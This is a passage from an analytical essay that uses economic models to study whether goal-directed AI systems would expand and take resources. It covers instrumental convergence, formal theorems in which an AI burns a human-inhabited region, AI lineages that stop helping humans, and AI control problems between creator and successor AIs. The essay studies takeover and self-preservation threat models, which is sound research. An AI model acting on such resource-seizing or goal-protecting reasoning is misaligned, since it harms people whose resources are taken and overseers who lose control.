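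With no deadline, an agent of this kind no longer builds first and consumes later, because too little consumption now would be a serious loss to it. To find its best plan, suppose that it forgoes one clip now, invests the output, and takes the proceeds as clips slightly later. The proceeds grow at the rate g. Waiting reduces their value for two reasons. The agent discounts them at the rate ρ, and if consumption is growing, each clip counts for less by the time it arrives, at a rate of σ times the growth of consumption. On the best plan it can't gain by shifting clips either way, so g has to equal ρ plus σ times the growth rate. Consumption and capacity therefore both grow at (g − ρ)/σ. Since capacity grows at g times the share of output invested, the share is

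(g − ρ)/(σg).

At g = 0.5 and ρ = 0.02, the results are as follows.

| Curvature, σ | Share invested | Yearly growth rate | Capacity after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 0.48 | 14,800 |
| 2 | 48% | 0.24 | 122 |
| 4 | 24% | 0.12 | 11 |

Two agents with identical technology and patience can differ more than a hundredfold in capacity after twenty years, only because one cares less about extra output. The agent with σ = 2 starts by consuming thirteen times as much as the agent with σ = 1, but the second agent's consumption overtakes the first's after about eleven years. All three agents keep growing, though. Curvature delays when an agent reaches a given size but doesn't prevent the agent from reaching it, unless some limit or change in the return intervenes.

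The formula also shows that some of these plans are close to having no solution. As σ falls from 1 to 0.96, the share invested rises from 96 to 100 per cent. At that point there is no best plan, for the same reason as when every clip counts equally. Growiec and Prettner similarly require the discount rate to exceed (1 − σ) times the growth rate, in this section's notation. Otherwise the total would be infinite and they could not compare one future with another.

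Ramsey found that a community with constant curvature should save a constant proportion of its income from capital. If it doesn't discount the future, that proportion doesn't depend on the rate of interest, which he thought paradoxical. The formula above gives the same result. With ρ = 0 and σ = 2, the agent invests half its output whether g is 0.05 or 5. Faster technology makes investment more rewarding, but it also makes the agent richer later, so it needs its savings less. In this case, the two effects cancel exactly.

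This may not apply to a paperclip AI. Diminishing value affects the schedule here because the agent values each year's clips separately, much as a person needs dinner every day. If an AI instead cares about the total number of clips at the deadline, diminishing value makes no difference under certainty, just as in the one-period model. So we can't infer slower growth from diminishing value unless we know whether the AI values each year's clips separately or only the final total.

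### A goal that the agent can finish

Suppose instead that the AI wants exactly 100 units of clips, as soon as possible. Without investing, it would take 100 years. If it builds until capacity is K and then makes clips, the second phase takes 100/K years. Building more shortens the second phase but lengthens the first, and the AI finishes soonest if it stops building when K equals g × 100, or 50. It reaches that capacity after 7.8 years, makes clips for two more, and finishes after 9.8. It has no use for a capacity of 51, even if it could take over the rest of the world at no risk.

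Computer scientists have exactly solved a version of this problem for Cookie Clicker, a browser game in which players collect cookies and can spend them on items that produce more cookies. The paper *Cookie Clicker* (Demaine, Ito and colleagues, 2018) examines how a player can reach a given number of cookies in the shortest time. It proves that the best strategy always consists of a Buying Phase, in which the player spends everything on production, followed by a Waiting Phase, in which the player buys nothing. It also shows that if the next step is to buy something, the player should buy it as soon as possible, because delaying the same purchase loses the cookies that the item would have produced in the meantime.

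If an item costs y cookies and adds x cookies a second, the player should stop buying once the production rate exceeds Mx/y − x. With years in place of seconds, and M = 100, x = 1 and y = 2, the player should stop at a rate of about 50, as in the smooth model. The paper's approximate formula for the time also gives 9.8 years. Adding up the purchases one by one gives about 11 years, because a player who can buy only whole machines has to save up for each one before it produces anything.

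In the actual game, each copy of an item costs 15 per cent more than the one before. Under the stopping rule, our AI would then buy 11 machines instead of about 49 and take 18 years to finish. Rising costs therefore reduce building far more than any plausible discount rate would.

When two kinds of machine are on sale, the order of purchase also matters. Demaine and colleagues show that if the target is large enough, the player should buy the cheap item at first and later switch to the expensive, more efficient one. Suppose a small furnace costs 2 and adds 1 to capacity, while a large one costs 30 and adds 30. The large furnace adds twice as much capacity for the money, but an AI that intends to buy one of each should buy the small one first if its capacity is below 28, because saving for the large one would otherwise take too long. An AI that starts with crude equipment may therefore be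 following the best route to advanced equipment.

Finding the exact best order of purchases can be very hard. Several extended versions of the game, including one where the player starts with some cookies and one where decisions come at fixed intervals, are NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But in the standard game with rising prices, a simple rule that picks the best-looking purchase each time comes very close to the optimum for large targets. An AI could therefore gain nearly all the benefits of investment without planning perfectly.

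Reaching a target quickly and making the most by a deadline are closely related problems. An AI that wanted 16,200 units as soon as possible would build for 18 years and make clips for two, just like an AI that wanted as many as possible in 20 years. A finite goal limits how much an AI needs to expand, but the expansion could still be enormous. How much the goal restrains the AI depends on the size of the target and the reward for reaching it early. An AI that wants 100 units as soon as possible would build up to a capacity of 50, while one that only needs them by year 20 can stop at about 6.

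Ramsey called the highest rate of enjoyment that a community could reach "Bliss". He noted that enjoyment might stop rising with capital either because more capital would no longer raise income or leisure, or because the community would have no use for more income. Even with such an end point, the best plan could be to save a great deal. In his illustration, a family that reaches Bliss at £5,000 a year and now has £500 should save about £300 of it, which Ramsey admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. AI systems might not have goals with such an end point. Bostrom's example of an AI that counts its 32 paperclips forever shows that even a goal that specifies a small number may not have one.

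### What the goal leaves out

Growiec and Prettner apply Ramsey's model to an AI that has taken over the economy. Because machines can do all the work, output is roughly proportional to capital, as in the factory model here. The AI divides output between investment and a good it values, and maximises the discounted value of that good over an endless future. The good is what people consume if the AI's goals match human welfare, or something else, such as paperclips, if it doesn't care about people at all.

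Their more interesting case is an AI whose goal is nearly right. Human consumption has two parts, C₁ and C₂, and the AI's goal includes only C₁. C₂ might be fresh water, certain nutrients or breathable air. A unit spent on C₂ adds nothing to the AI's score and leaves one unit less for C₁ or for investment, so even an AI with no hostility toward people sets C₂ to its minimum, typically zero.

The result doesn't depend on how much the AI invests. An AI with a discount rate above g, which never builds anything, would also spend nothing on C₂, and so would the AI that wants 100 units and then stops, as long as it controls the resources that C₂ requires. The date of the switch, the discount rate and the curvature of the goal determine how large the AI's factory becomes, but not whether the AI looks after anything outside its goal. In practice, a small factory is still safer for people because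 it leaves more resources under others' control. Growiec and Prettner's model doesn't include this effect because it begins with the takeover, when no one else controls any resources.

This conclusion also depends on full automation. If the AI needed human workers, food and clean air for them would be an investment, and it would spend on C₂ as long as the workers produced enough in return. Growiec and Prettner also assume that shortages of energy and hardware won't hold back growth. They argue verbally that an AI would want ever more energy from a finite supply, but in their equations for these cases, people lose out because the AI has no reason to spend anything on them, even while the economy grows.

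Growiec and Prettner add that the AI may at first be unable to provide C₁ without C₂. If so, and if people need both, they survive as a by-product of the AI's goal until it discovers how to separate the two. Investment does matter here, because an AI that invested heavily in research for the sake of C₁ might make that discovery much sooner than one that kept its existing methods.

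## The case that goal-directed agents expand

In the models so far, whether an AI builds before it makes clips depends on its horizon, its discount rate and the return on investment. People who expect AI systems to expand can accept this, but they argue that for nearly all goals, in nearly all situations, these factors would make it better to build capacity and acquire resources. Another argument is that, whatever most AI systems choose, a few that reinvest more than the others will eventually hold most of the resources.

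### Why the final goal might hardly matter

The entry *Instrumental convergence* on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, describes a traveller who lands on a distant planet and finds a huge structure of metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. He can't tell what the builders wanted, but he can be fairly sure that there were builders, because moving matter and energy efficiently helps with making cars, computers and nearly everything else. Diamonds and paperclips have almost nothing in common, but the best way to carry power to a diamond factory is probably also the best way to carry it to a paperclip factory.

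Bostrom states the general claim as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because these goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. He pairs this thesis with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence is therefore hard to predict, since it might, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Instrumental convergence makes its behavior partly predictable, and more so at higher levels of intelligence, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it achieve its goal.

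Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had already reached a similar conclusion by starting from self-improvement. A system with a goal can pursue it better with a better design, so it has reason to study how it works and improve itself. Improving itself then leads it to clarify its goal and express it as a utility function, which assigns a score to every outcome. Such a system would protect its utility function from change, protect itself from harm, acquire resources, and use them efficiently. Omohundro calls these tendencies *drives* because they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a talk on the paper, Omohundro told AI researchers that almost every sufficiently powerful system would converge on the same architecture, including all the systems discussed at their conference.

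Omohundro argues that a self-improving system becomes an optimiser even if nobody built it as one. If he is right, designing a less single-minded system gives only temporary protection. But the argument requires that the system can redesign how it makes choices and would, by its present standards, prefer the new way. A system that also has other goals, such as staying within its instructions, might not prefer it.

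Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) lists four drives of self-improving systems: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. It adds that these systems would divide their physical and computational resources according to a universal principle, which Omohundro called the "Resource Balance Principle" in a talk. An optimiser would reach this balance by moving resources between uses until the last unit was equally valuable in each. The paperclip factory reached it when it stopped investing at a marginal return of one.

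Every computation and every physical action uses space, time, matter and energy, so, in Omohundro's words, "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources". Better technology is similarly useful because it lets an agent do more of almost anything with the same inputs. Arbital adds that investing early lets an agent spread the resources it spends on an invention over more uses.

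But a plan can help an agent reach its goal without being the best one available. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but she would do better to buy one for $400. To predict that agents will acquire resources, we have to believe that no plan without acquisition would serve them better. Arbital considers this belief reasonable for something as general as acquiring resources, but much less so for a specific method such as mining with pickaxes.

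Arbital also states that an agent would use all available resources if, for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule of energy. Even an AI that only wants to keep a button pressed might meet this condition, because it could use the energy of one more star to raise its probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999.

This condition requires the agent not only to have a use for more resources, but also to gain more from them than it uses up in getting them. Arbital's version for paperclips is that a better plan would exist "if more energy were available and acquired". The AI with r(θ) = 20√θ always had a use for more resources, but it still left 100 of its 300 units alone.

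Some agents would also stop investing in themselves once they had what they needed. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. Similarly, an AI might want to become more intelligent only while it still had difficult problems to solve.

Another exception applies to agents that need partners. Bostrom notes that an agent might miss out on good deals if others can't trust it to keep its promises. It could therefore have reason to adopt keeping its commitments as a new final goal and to let others verify the change. An AI that did this while it was weak might still keep its bargains after it became strong enough to break them.

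Arbital allows that an AI with a small task and a penalty for side effects would take only the minimum it needed, but claims that engineers would have to build such an AI on purpose and, if they failed, would probably get one that sought more. To define "most goals", Arbital suggests listing all short computer programs that could serve as utility functions and asking whether at least 90 per cent of them would favour a given strategy. Engineers don't choose goals at random from such a list, which some philosophers raise as an objection. Arbital says explicitly that its claim is not a forecast of what any particular laboratory will build.

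### A mathematical model of taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, express the argument as a set of theorems. They divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action in each region and decides which of its resources to send there. Some actions are possible only with certain resources, and an action can use resources up or produce new ones. The agent's score is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region:

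U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

It picks whichever sequence of actions leads to the highest score.

Technology counts as a resource in this model. The right furnace, for example, gives the agent a new action, which is turning scrap into usable steel. Space travel works the same way, since the agent can't do anything in a distant region until it has obtained and used the resources needed to get there. The model therefore treats investing in technology and collecting raw materials as the same kind of activity, because both give the agent more possible actions later. Extra resources never harm the agent, because it can leave them unused.

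The theorems concern a region to which the agent is *indifferent*, meaning that the region's final state doesn't affect the agent's score. For a paperclip AI, this might be a forest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions in a region a *cheap lunch* if every action gives back at least the resources it used and at least one action also produces something new. Their example is solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make but later return that energy. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that requires no resources to start.

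Suppose the paperclip AI can make 100 clips without touching the forest and has ten idle units of energy. If it lends them to a sawmill in the forest for one step, it gets them back along with some timber.

- **Theorem 1.** If a cheap lunch uses only resources that some best plan leaves idle, and the agent is indifferent to the region, then there is a best plan that takes new resources from the region. The AI might have no use for the timber at all. A plan that includes cutting it then scores exactly as well as one that doesn't, so we can't rule out either. If the timber is a free lunch, this holds whatever the AI wants elsewhere.
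- **Theorem 2.** If the new resources also allow a better result than the agent could achieve without them, then every best plan takes something from the region. If the timber lets the AI make 120 clips instead of 100, it will cut some timber.
- **Theorem 3.** The same holds for an agent that cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could ever matter to it. An AI for which the forest could make a difference of at most 15 clips would still cut timber to gain 20. If the forest could make a difference of 30, the theorem doesn't settle what it would do.

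The proofs are short. Theorem 2 follows from comparing the plan that uses the timber with any plan that takes nothing from the forest. The second plan can make at most 100 clips, because it has only the resources from elsewhere. The forest contributes the same amount to the AI's score either way, so the second plan scores lower. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems aren't mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They wanted to make that argument's assumptions precise.

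### The Bit Universe

The theorems are about whether an agent takes anything from a region, not about how much. Benson-Tilsen and Soares examine the larger claim with a toy world, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells that each contain a 0, a 1 or disorder. The agent can burn a cell that contains a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and leaves the cell disordered forever. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it may value 1s more in some regions than in others.

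In this example, there are two regions of four cells each. Humans live in the first, which reads 1010, as they want it to. The second reads 0000 and is the only one the AI cares about. The AI starts with no energy. A dash stands for a burnt cell.

| What the AI does | Human region | Other region | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1010 | 0000 | 0 |
| Leaves the human region alone | 1010 | 11–– | 2 |
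| Burns the human region | –––– | 1111 | 4 |

If the AI leaves the humans alone, it must burn half of its own region to improve the other half. Burning the human region instead doubles its score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that when the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the human region has cells, every best plan burns all or all but one of the human region's cells.

Caring about the human region doesn't necessarily lead an AI to protect it. If the AI values a 1 there a quarter as much as a 1 elsewhere, it still burns the whole region. If it values a 1 there twice as much, it burns three cells of the other region and sets the human region to 1111. In both cases, the humans lose the 1010 pattern they had and wanted to keep. An AI would leave that pattern alone only if its own goal favoured it, or something close to it, strongly enough.

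The agent exhausts the human region because returns in the Bit Universe don't diminish. Each cell yields one unit of energy, the agent needs no equipment to burn it, and the last cell is as easy to burn as the first. The requirement of enough 0s elsewhere ensures that the agent never runs out of uses for the energy. If the other region contained only one 0, the agent would burn one human cell and stop. The example again meets the two conditions in Gans's Proposition 1, that the agent can take everything and that it has a use for all of it.

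### From the theorems to the real world

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that, under very general assumptions, rational agents will tend to seize all available resources. This claim is stronger than their theorems support. Theorem 2 implies only that the agent will take at least one action that produces something new. An AI would satisfy that by putting up a single solar panel in a desert, or by buying timber from a willing forester, if the trade left it with more than it started with.

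The definition of a cheap lunch also leaves out much of what makes investment a hard choice. A cheap lunch uses only idle resources, so the agent never has to give up a clip for it. Read strictly, the definition requires every step to return what it used, so a solar panel counts only if one step is long enough to cover both making the panel and recovering the energy. The score depends only on the final state, so the agent has no reason to prefer early gains to later ones. It can also act in every region at once, whereas an AI with a fixed number of robots might leave a forest alone for a long time while it worked on something better.

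For people, the theorems matter most if the places where they live offer more resources than extracting them would use up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it implausible that extraction would run at a loss. Each square metre of land receives on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on it hold on the order of a hundred million joules. Humans already live off this surplus. By these figures, burning everything alive on a piece of land would yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, so an expanding AI would gain more from covering the land with solar panels, though either would leave little room for people.

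The physicist Frank Tipler has suggested that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an AI might find it easier to collect sunlight in the asteroid belt and still come back for the Earth, because the Earth would add to what it already had. Tipler would need to show that stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields. This reply is convincing for an agent with no deadline and no shortage of attention. An AI that had only a few years would start with the work that yielded the most and might never get to the rest.

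Others expect AI systems to trade. The AI researcher Mark Waser argued that cooperation is itself a convergent instrumental goal, and J. Storrs Hall argued that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to gain from trade. In the model, an agent trades and cooperates only while this brings in more resources than force or other means would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think Waser's view is reasonable for a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. An AI with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage would rearrange the region where humans live if that yielded more, regardless of whether people could still live there. Arbital's discussion of property rights uses the same comparison. Trading with people may produce more paperclips than doing nothing, but an unopposed AI would compare it with turning all reachable matter into paperclips, which would make 10⁵⁵ of them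 in Arbital's example.

The disagreement about trade is mostly about how much power the AI has. Gans's AI trades voluntarily when it lacks power, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares would expect the same. Their theorems don't show how an AI would become so much stronger than everyone else, or whether it would want to.

They assume the agent finds the best of all feasible plans, which they describe as tantamount to being more or less omniscient. They argue that if stripping a region of its resources is the best plan, a powerful system that only approximates an optimiser would probably do it too, provided it could work out how. But they say the model isn't suited to predicting when a limited system would start to behave this way. The agent also stands outside its universe, so the model can only crudely represent the agent's destruction or its need for hardware.

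*Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (Neyer, 2022) addresses this gap. Neyer describes himself as an amateur, though he had worked on data-centre reliability at Google. He points out that any part of an AI's hardware can break, and that the AI relies on a worldwide supply chain to replace it. He had seen how hard it was to get a robot to plug optical cables back in reliably. Humans do such work cheaply and repair themselves. An AI that doesn't fully understand what keeps it running might therefore look after people to avoid accidentally killing itself.

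Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that this was a good argument against suddenly killing humans but not against gradually automating them away. Neyer welcomed the distinction and suggested watching for a fully automated data centre that could repair everything inside it. Aaro Salosensaari, another commenter, described a worse possibility, in which an AI that misunderstood its own needs might copy itself onto every available machine and damage the economy that makes new ones. Whether the AI's ignorance protected people or harmed them could therefore depend on whether it realised how little it knew.

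### Agents that reinvest outgrow the rest

Even if designers make nearly all AI systems spend most of their output on their tasks and little on growth, the exceptions could end up with most of the resources.

Suppose two agents start with the same capacity, and each would grow at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year if it reinvested all its output. One reinvests 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent, so their capacities grow at 45 and 5 per cent a year. After ten years, the first agent's capacity is e^((0.45 − 0.05) × 10), or about 55, times the second's. If they reinvest only once a year, it is about 25 times the second's.

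Suppose one agent of the first type competes with 99 of the second, who prefer to stay small. It begins with one per cent of all capacity, passes half after about eleven and a half years, and has 97 per cent after twenty. This can happen without any agent changing its preferences or taking anything from another.

The agent that reinvests uses only a tenth of its output to make clips, but it still overtakes a modest agent in yearly clip production after five and a half years, and in total clips made after a little more than eight.

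An agent that reinvested everything would grow faster still. The AI that postpones its clips forever fails by its own standard, but it would outgrow every agent that stopped to make clips. This kind of selection depends on how fast agents grow, not on how well they achieve their goals, so it could produce a world of factories even if hardly any designer or AI wanted one.

Falling returns don't remove the advantage of patience. Suppose two agents have discount rates of 2 and 10 per cent, and the return on investment falls as total capacity grows. Once the return has fallen to 6 per cent, the first agent still gains by investing, while the second prefers to run down what it has. Becker (1980) proved that when households differ in patience and can't borrow against their future wages, the most patient household owns all the capital in the long run. The others still have their wages to live on,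 but an AI or a person might have no wages in an economy where machines did all the work.

How quickly this happens depends on the gap between growth rates. If the agents reinvested 50 and 40 per cent instead of 90 and 10, the 55-fold lead would take eighty years to develop. With the original shares but a return of 5 per cent, it would take a hundred years. The argument also holds only if agents keep what they build and go on reinvesting at the same rate. The 99 modest agents still hold nearly two thirds of all capacity after ten years, so they could tax the large one or refuse to supply it, if they noticed in time and could agree on what to do.

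### AI lineages that depend on human help

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when competition of this kind would favour AI systems that help people. They study *lineages*, groups of AI systems that share a policy, such as the copies in one model family. One generation is a cycle of training and deployment that lasts from a few months to a year. The systems in a lineage earn revenue and attention, which support more copies. A lineage can put this yield into replication, services for humans, or the ability to recover from failures on its own. The systems don't need to plan this, because lineages with better policies become more common.

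In most generations nothing goes wrong, and a system that helps humans produces a fraction c fewer copies than one that only replicates. But with probability p, a shock hits the whole lineage at once, such as a failure in software or hardware that all its copies share, and the systems need someone to restore them. If humans mainly restore systems that have helped them, helping works like insurance against these shocks.

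Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, a lineage that doubles nine times and then loses everything ends up with nothing. In the long run, the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth wins, so avoiding heavy losses can matter more than growing fast in good times. Suppose humans restore only the helpful systems and a lineage has no other means of recovery. If a share f of its systems helps, the lineage chosen by competition maximises

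p × log f + (1 − p) × log(1 − cf),

and the best share is f = p/c. With a shock in 5 per cent of generations and a cost of 10 per cent, half of the systems help. A lineage in which none did would disappear at the first shock.

### When a lineage replaces human help

Lo and Zhao then let lineages invest in their own recovery. Each unit of yield invested this way provides ζ units of recovery after a shock. A unit spent on helping humans provides r·h/c units, where h is how much restoration each system gets from humans and r measures how accurately humans direct it. If humans restore helpful systems with probability s and the others with probability 1 − s, then r = 2s − 1, which is 1 when humans never make a mistake and 0 when they choose at random.

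Under Proposition 1, which assumes that p is no larger than c, the winning lineage uses only the more productive safeguard. The lineage never invests in its own recovery if ζ is below r·h/c, and none of its systems help humans if ζ is above that value. A mixture of the two safeguards can survive only when ζ equals r·h/c.

One of Lo and Zhao's examples has p = 0.05, c = 0.10, s = 0.95 and h = 1, which puts the dividing line at nine. Just below it, about 45 per cent of the systems help humans as a safety measure, which uses about 4.5 per cent of the lineage's yield. Just above it, no systems help, and the same share goes to the lineage's own recovery instead. A small improvement in technology could therefore end the help abruptly, after a long period with no apparent change.

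The abruptness depends on Lo and Zhao's assumption that the tenth unit invested in recovery is as productive as the first. If returns fell, as they do in Gans's model, a lineage would build its own recovery capacity until the marginal return dropped to that of helping humans, then put its remaining resources into helping humans. People would then lose the help gradually, and perhaps never entirely.

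AI systems' dependence on humans protects humans only if people distinguish helpful systems from others and restore the helpful ones first, and if a lineage has little capacity to recover on its own. If people restored all systems equally, helping would put a lineage at a disadvantage and bring no benefit in return, however much it needed humans. If shocks occur in 2 per cent of generations and helping puts a lineage at a 10 per cent disadvantage, competition eliminates helping once a lineage can provide for itself about a fifth of what humans would provide. This happens even if humans never make a mistake.

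A growing AI population can undermine the arrangement without any new technology. If human capacity for restoration is limited, each system's share shrinks as the number of systems increases, while its own capacity stays the same. If the population can grow without human help, it eventually becomes so large that helping people is no longer worthwhile for each system. People may also stop choosing AI systems carefully, because evaluating them takes effort and everyone benefits from the result. Lo and Zhao show that people who make this effort become rarer with each generation if they gain nothing extra from it.

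Even lineages that help people may not help enough for them to survive, because the share of helpful systems that is best for a lineage can be lower than the share people need. In the model, helpful systems raise the growth of the human population and the others lower it. These effects are stronger when there are more AI systems per person.

Complete dependence protects people in a different way. If an AI lineage can't recover without humans, and people's ability to restore it shrinks with the human population, then AI systems that harm people also weaken themselves. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the human population declines, the next shocks destroy most of the AI systems because hardly anyone is left to restore them, and the human population recovers. Under the model's assumptions, such AI systems can't drive the human population to zero. This is close to Neyer's argument but doesn't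 require the AI to understand its situation.

Once lineages can recover and keep growing by themselves, the outcome can depend on luck. In another simulation, early shocks held back the AI population long enough for the human population to grow, which made human help more valuable and led more systems to earn it. From the same starting point with fewer early shocks, the human population declined towards zero. People came out ahead within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 random sequences.

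Lo and Zhao caution that their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of how often shocks would occur or how AI would affect human numbers. They also assume the harm to people instead of deriving it from an economic model. This matters because even the systems in their model that help nobody earn revenue, and most AI revenue today comes from people paying for something they want. The model also mostly leaves out the companies that decide which systems to copy. Lo and Zhao disclose that ChatGPT and Claude derived several of the mathematical results, although a reader can check Proposition 1 by hand.

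Selection in this model is also slow. The reinvesting agent gained its 55-fold lead in ten years because its growth rate was 40 percentage points higher. If two lineages differ by one percentage point per generation, the same lead takes 400 generations. Lo and Zhao estimate that in the three cases they simulated, a mixed population would typically need 600 to 2,200 generations to come close to the winning policy. If fifty AI generations pass in one human generation, that is at least three centuries. Companies and AI systems could deliberately change their policies many times in that period, so their choices would probably matter more than selection among their initial policies.

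## The case that an AI would hold back from what it cannot control

The arguments for expansion mostly assume that an agent keeps control of whatever it builds. An AI that expands by building other AI systems can't assume this, because a stronger system might turn on it. This is why Gans expects a paperclip AI to invest in technology but not in power. Peter Salib, a law professor, goes further, arguing that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to.

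### Paying for power

In the jungle model, the AI was stronger than everyone from the start. Gans next supposes that a newly activated AI has a strength of zero and must spend c(s) units of resources to reach strength s. He assumes that c never falls and is convex, so each further step in strength takes at least as many resources as the one before. An AI of strength y can take everything from people whose strength is below y.

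If people of strength s hold f(s), the AI chooses y to maximise

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y).

A little more strength brings in f(y) and uses up c′(y), so the AI compares the two, just as it compared the return on technology with 1.

Suppose people hold 100 units in total, spread evenly over all strengths from 0 to 1. If c(s) = 30s², the AI gains resources at a rate of 100 and uses them at a rate of only 60 even as it reaches full strength, so it chooses y = 1. It takes all 100 units, spends 30 on power and has 70 left for clips. If c(s) = 80s², it uses resources at a rate of 160s, which reaches 100 when s is 0.625, so it stops there. It takes 62.5 units, spends 31.25 and keeps 31.25. Overpowering everyone would leave it with only 20 units, because the strongest 37.5 per cent of people hold 37.5 units and overpowering them would take another 48.75.

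Gans's Proposition 2 gives two conditions, either of which is enough for the AI to take everything:

- f(s) > c′(s) at every strength s, so that a little more strength always brings in more than it uses up; or
- f′(s) ≤ c″(s) at every s, and f(1) > c′(1), so that the net gain from more strength never grows along the way and is still positive at the top.

If the gain never grows and is positive at the end, it is positive throughout, so the condition with f′ and c″ is a special case of the simpler one. The special case is useful because, once we know the gain never grows, we only need to check the strongest person. The AI with c(s) = 30s² meets both conditions, and the one with 80s² meets neither.

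How resources are distributed also affects whether the AI holds back. If the total stays at 100 but holdings rise with strength, so that f(s) = 200s, the weakest people own next to nothing. With c(s) = 80s², the AI then overpowers everyone instead of stopping at 0.625, because each stronger person holds more resources than the AI uses to overpower them. The AI ends up with 20 units instead of 31.25, and people lose everything.

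The AI also starts with nothing, so it can only gain power by using resources it has already taken. Gans requires that what it has taken from weaker people always cover the next step, which means that it can overpower the very weakest without using any resources. He notes that philosophers usually imagine the AI persuading people or trading services with them at this stage. If even the smallest amount of power required five units of resources up front, an AI that owned nothing and couldn't borrow would never begin, however much stronger people held.

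### Why a paperclip AI might refuse power

In this model the AI buys power much as it would buy a furnace. Gans then asks how it would actually become more powerful, and makes two assumptions:

- **A1:** An AI can improve itself only by employing one or more other AIs with targeted goals.
- **A2:** Improving power requires capabilities for accumulating power, which a research AI doesn't have.

A1 is based on the division of labour, whose application to mental work Gans traces to Charles Babbage in 1832. A paperclip AI would therefore build one specialist for research and another for accumulating power.

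Switching on such a specialist can create a *control problem*, which Gans defines by three conditions:

1. The new AI and whoever switches it on have different interests.
2. The new AI wants more resources than it could get from its creator and everyone no stronger than its creator.
3. The new AI is stronger than its creator.

When all three hold, the creator loses everything it has. People who switch on a paperclip AI could be in this position, and Gans's central observation is that the paperclip AI could be too when it switches on a power-seeking AI. An off-switch wouldn't necessarily help. In his Digitopoly post, Gans imagines the paperclip AI holding the off-switch for a Terminator-like AI, and points out that the stronger AI might see both the switch and its holder as threats.

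Proposition 3 states that, under A1 and A2, an AI that doesn't itself accumulate power will never activate one that does. In Gans's proof, the power-seeking AI's only goal is power, so it spends every unit it can reach on becoming more powerful, including the units that the paperclip AI was using. A rule forcing it to hand over whatever it didn't need wouldn't help, because it would always need everything. The paperclip AI therefore gets some paperclips only if it doesn't activate the power-seeking AI.

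However, the paperclip AI can safely activate a research AI, because it can withhold resources from an AI with no power. It also does not have to worry that the research AI will build a power-seeking AI, because the research AI would lose its own resources to that AI and so would refuse to build it too.

Under the proposition, the AI therefore holds back from taking resources but not from investing in technology. An AI that could obtain its materials through trade would still invest until the marginal return fell to one. Gans's argument would fail if research often produced power by accident, as with the torch that can cut up anyone's car, but assumption A2 rules this out.

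Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could give the power-seeking AI a better goal, such as acquiring resources and handing them over. He replies that such an AI could never be certain its job was finished. It would keep itself running in case it was needed again, and keep accumulating power in case it needed more, using resources that the paperclip AI would rather make into clips. This reply is convincing if the power-seeking AI cares only about doing its job. If it also wanted paperclips, it would recognize that resources used to gain power could have been made into clips, and would stop when the paperclip AI would have. Gans's reply therefore depends largely on whether one AI can pass its own goal on to another.

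### Whether people would be no worse off

Gans concludes that humans "cannot be made worse off" by an AI without power, because it has to trade for what it needs. This is true of people who trade with it and understand what they are agreeing to, but other people could still be worse off.

Gans's first model includes resources that belong to nobody (x₀), but his model of power assumes that people hold everything. The AI that could extract 20√θ units wanted 200 of the 300 in its world. If people owned only 100 units and nobody owned the other 200, such as fish, river water or metal on the seabed, the AI could take all it wanted without overpowering anyone. But if it took the fish, people who had lived by fishing would be worse off.

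Production also has side effects. A factory that has paid a fair price for every tonne of scrap can still poison a neighbour's well. Prices change too. If the AI offers twice the usual price for steel, scrap dealers gain and builders lose. Someone who sold services that the AI now sells for less may lose his income, although nobody has taken anything from him.

Human companies already cause all these losses, and governments respond with fishing quotas, pollution laws and unemployment insurance, with mixed success. Gans's argument supports the narrower conclusion that an AI without power can't rob people. That would still rule out Bostrom's ending, unless the AI could buy the planet's resources.

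The conclusion also relies on property rights, which the jungle doesn't have. There, an AI of zero strength couldn't keep anything that a stronger person wanted, including metal it had bought. Gans suggests that property rules might be self-enforcing, because the AI would gain more from their protection than from breaking them. That would give the AI a reason to respect the rules, but people would also have to respect the AI's property, or it would have little reason to refrain from seeking power.

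### Salib's doubt about self-improvement

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, calls Gans's assumptions strong and contestable, and tries to do without them. He accepts the standard reasons why a very capable AI would endanger humans, namely the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses and the difficulty of giving an AI the intended goal. He argues that the same reasons apply when an AI builds a better AI. He uses words such as "fear" metaphorically, since he assumes only that the AI acts as if it had goals and fears.

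This would restrain more than Gans's argument does, because it covers an AI's research on itself as well as its pursuit of power. But it wouldn't stop an AI from building furnaces, so an AI that refused to improve itself could still expand a great deal.

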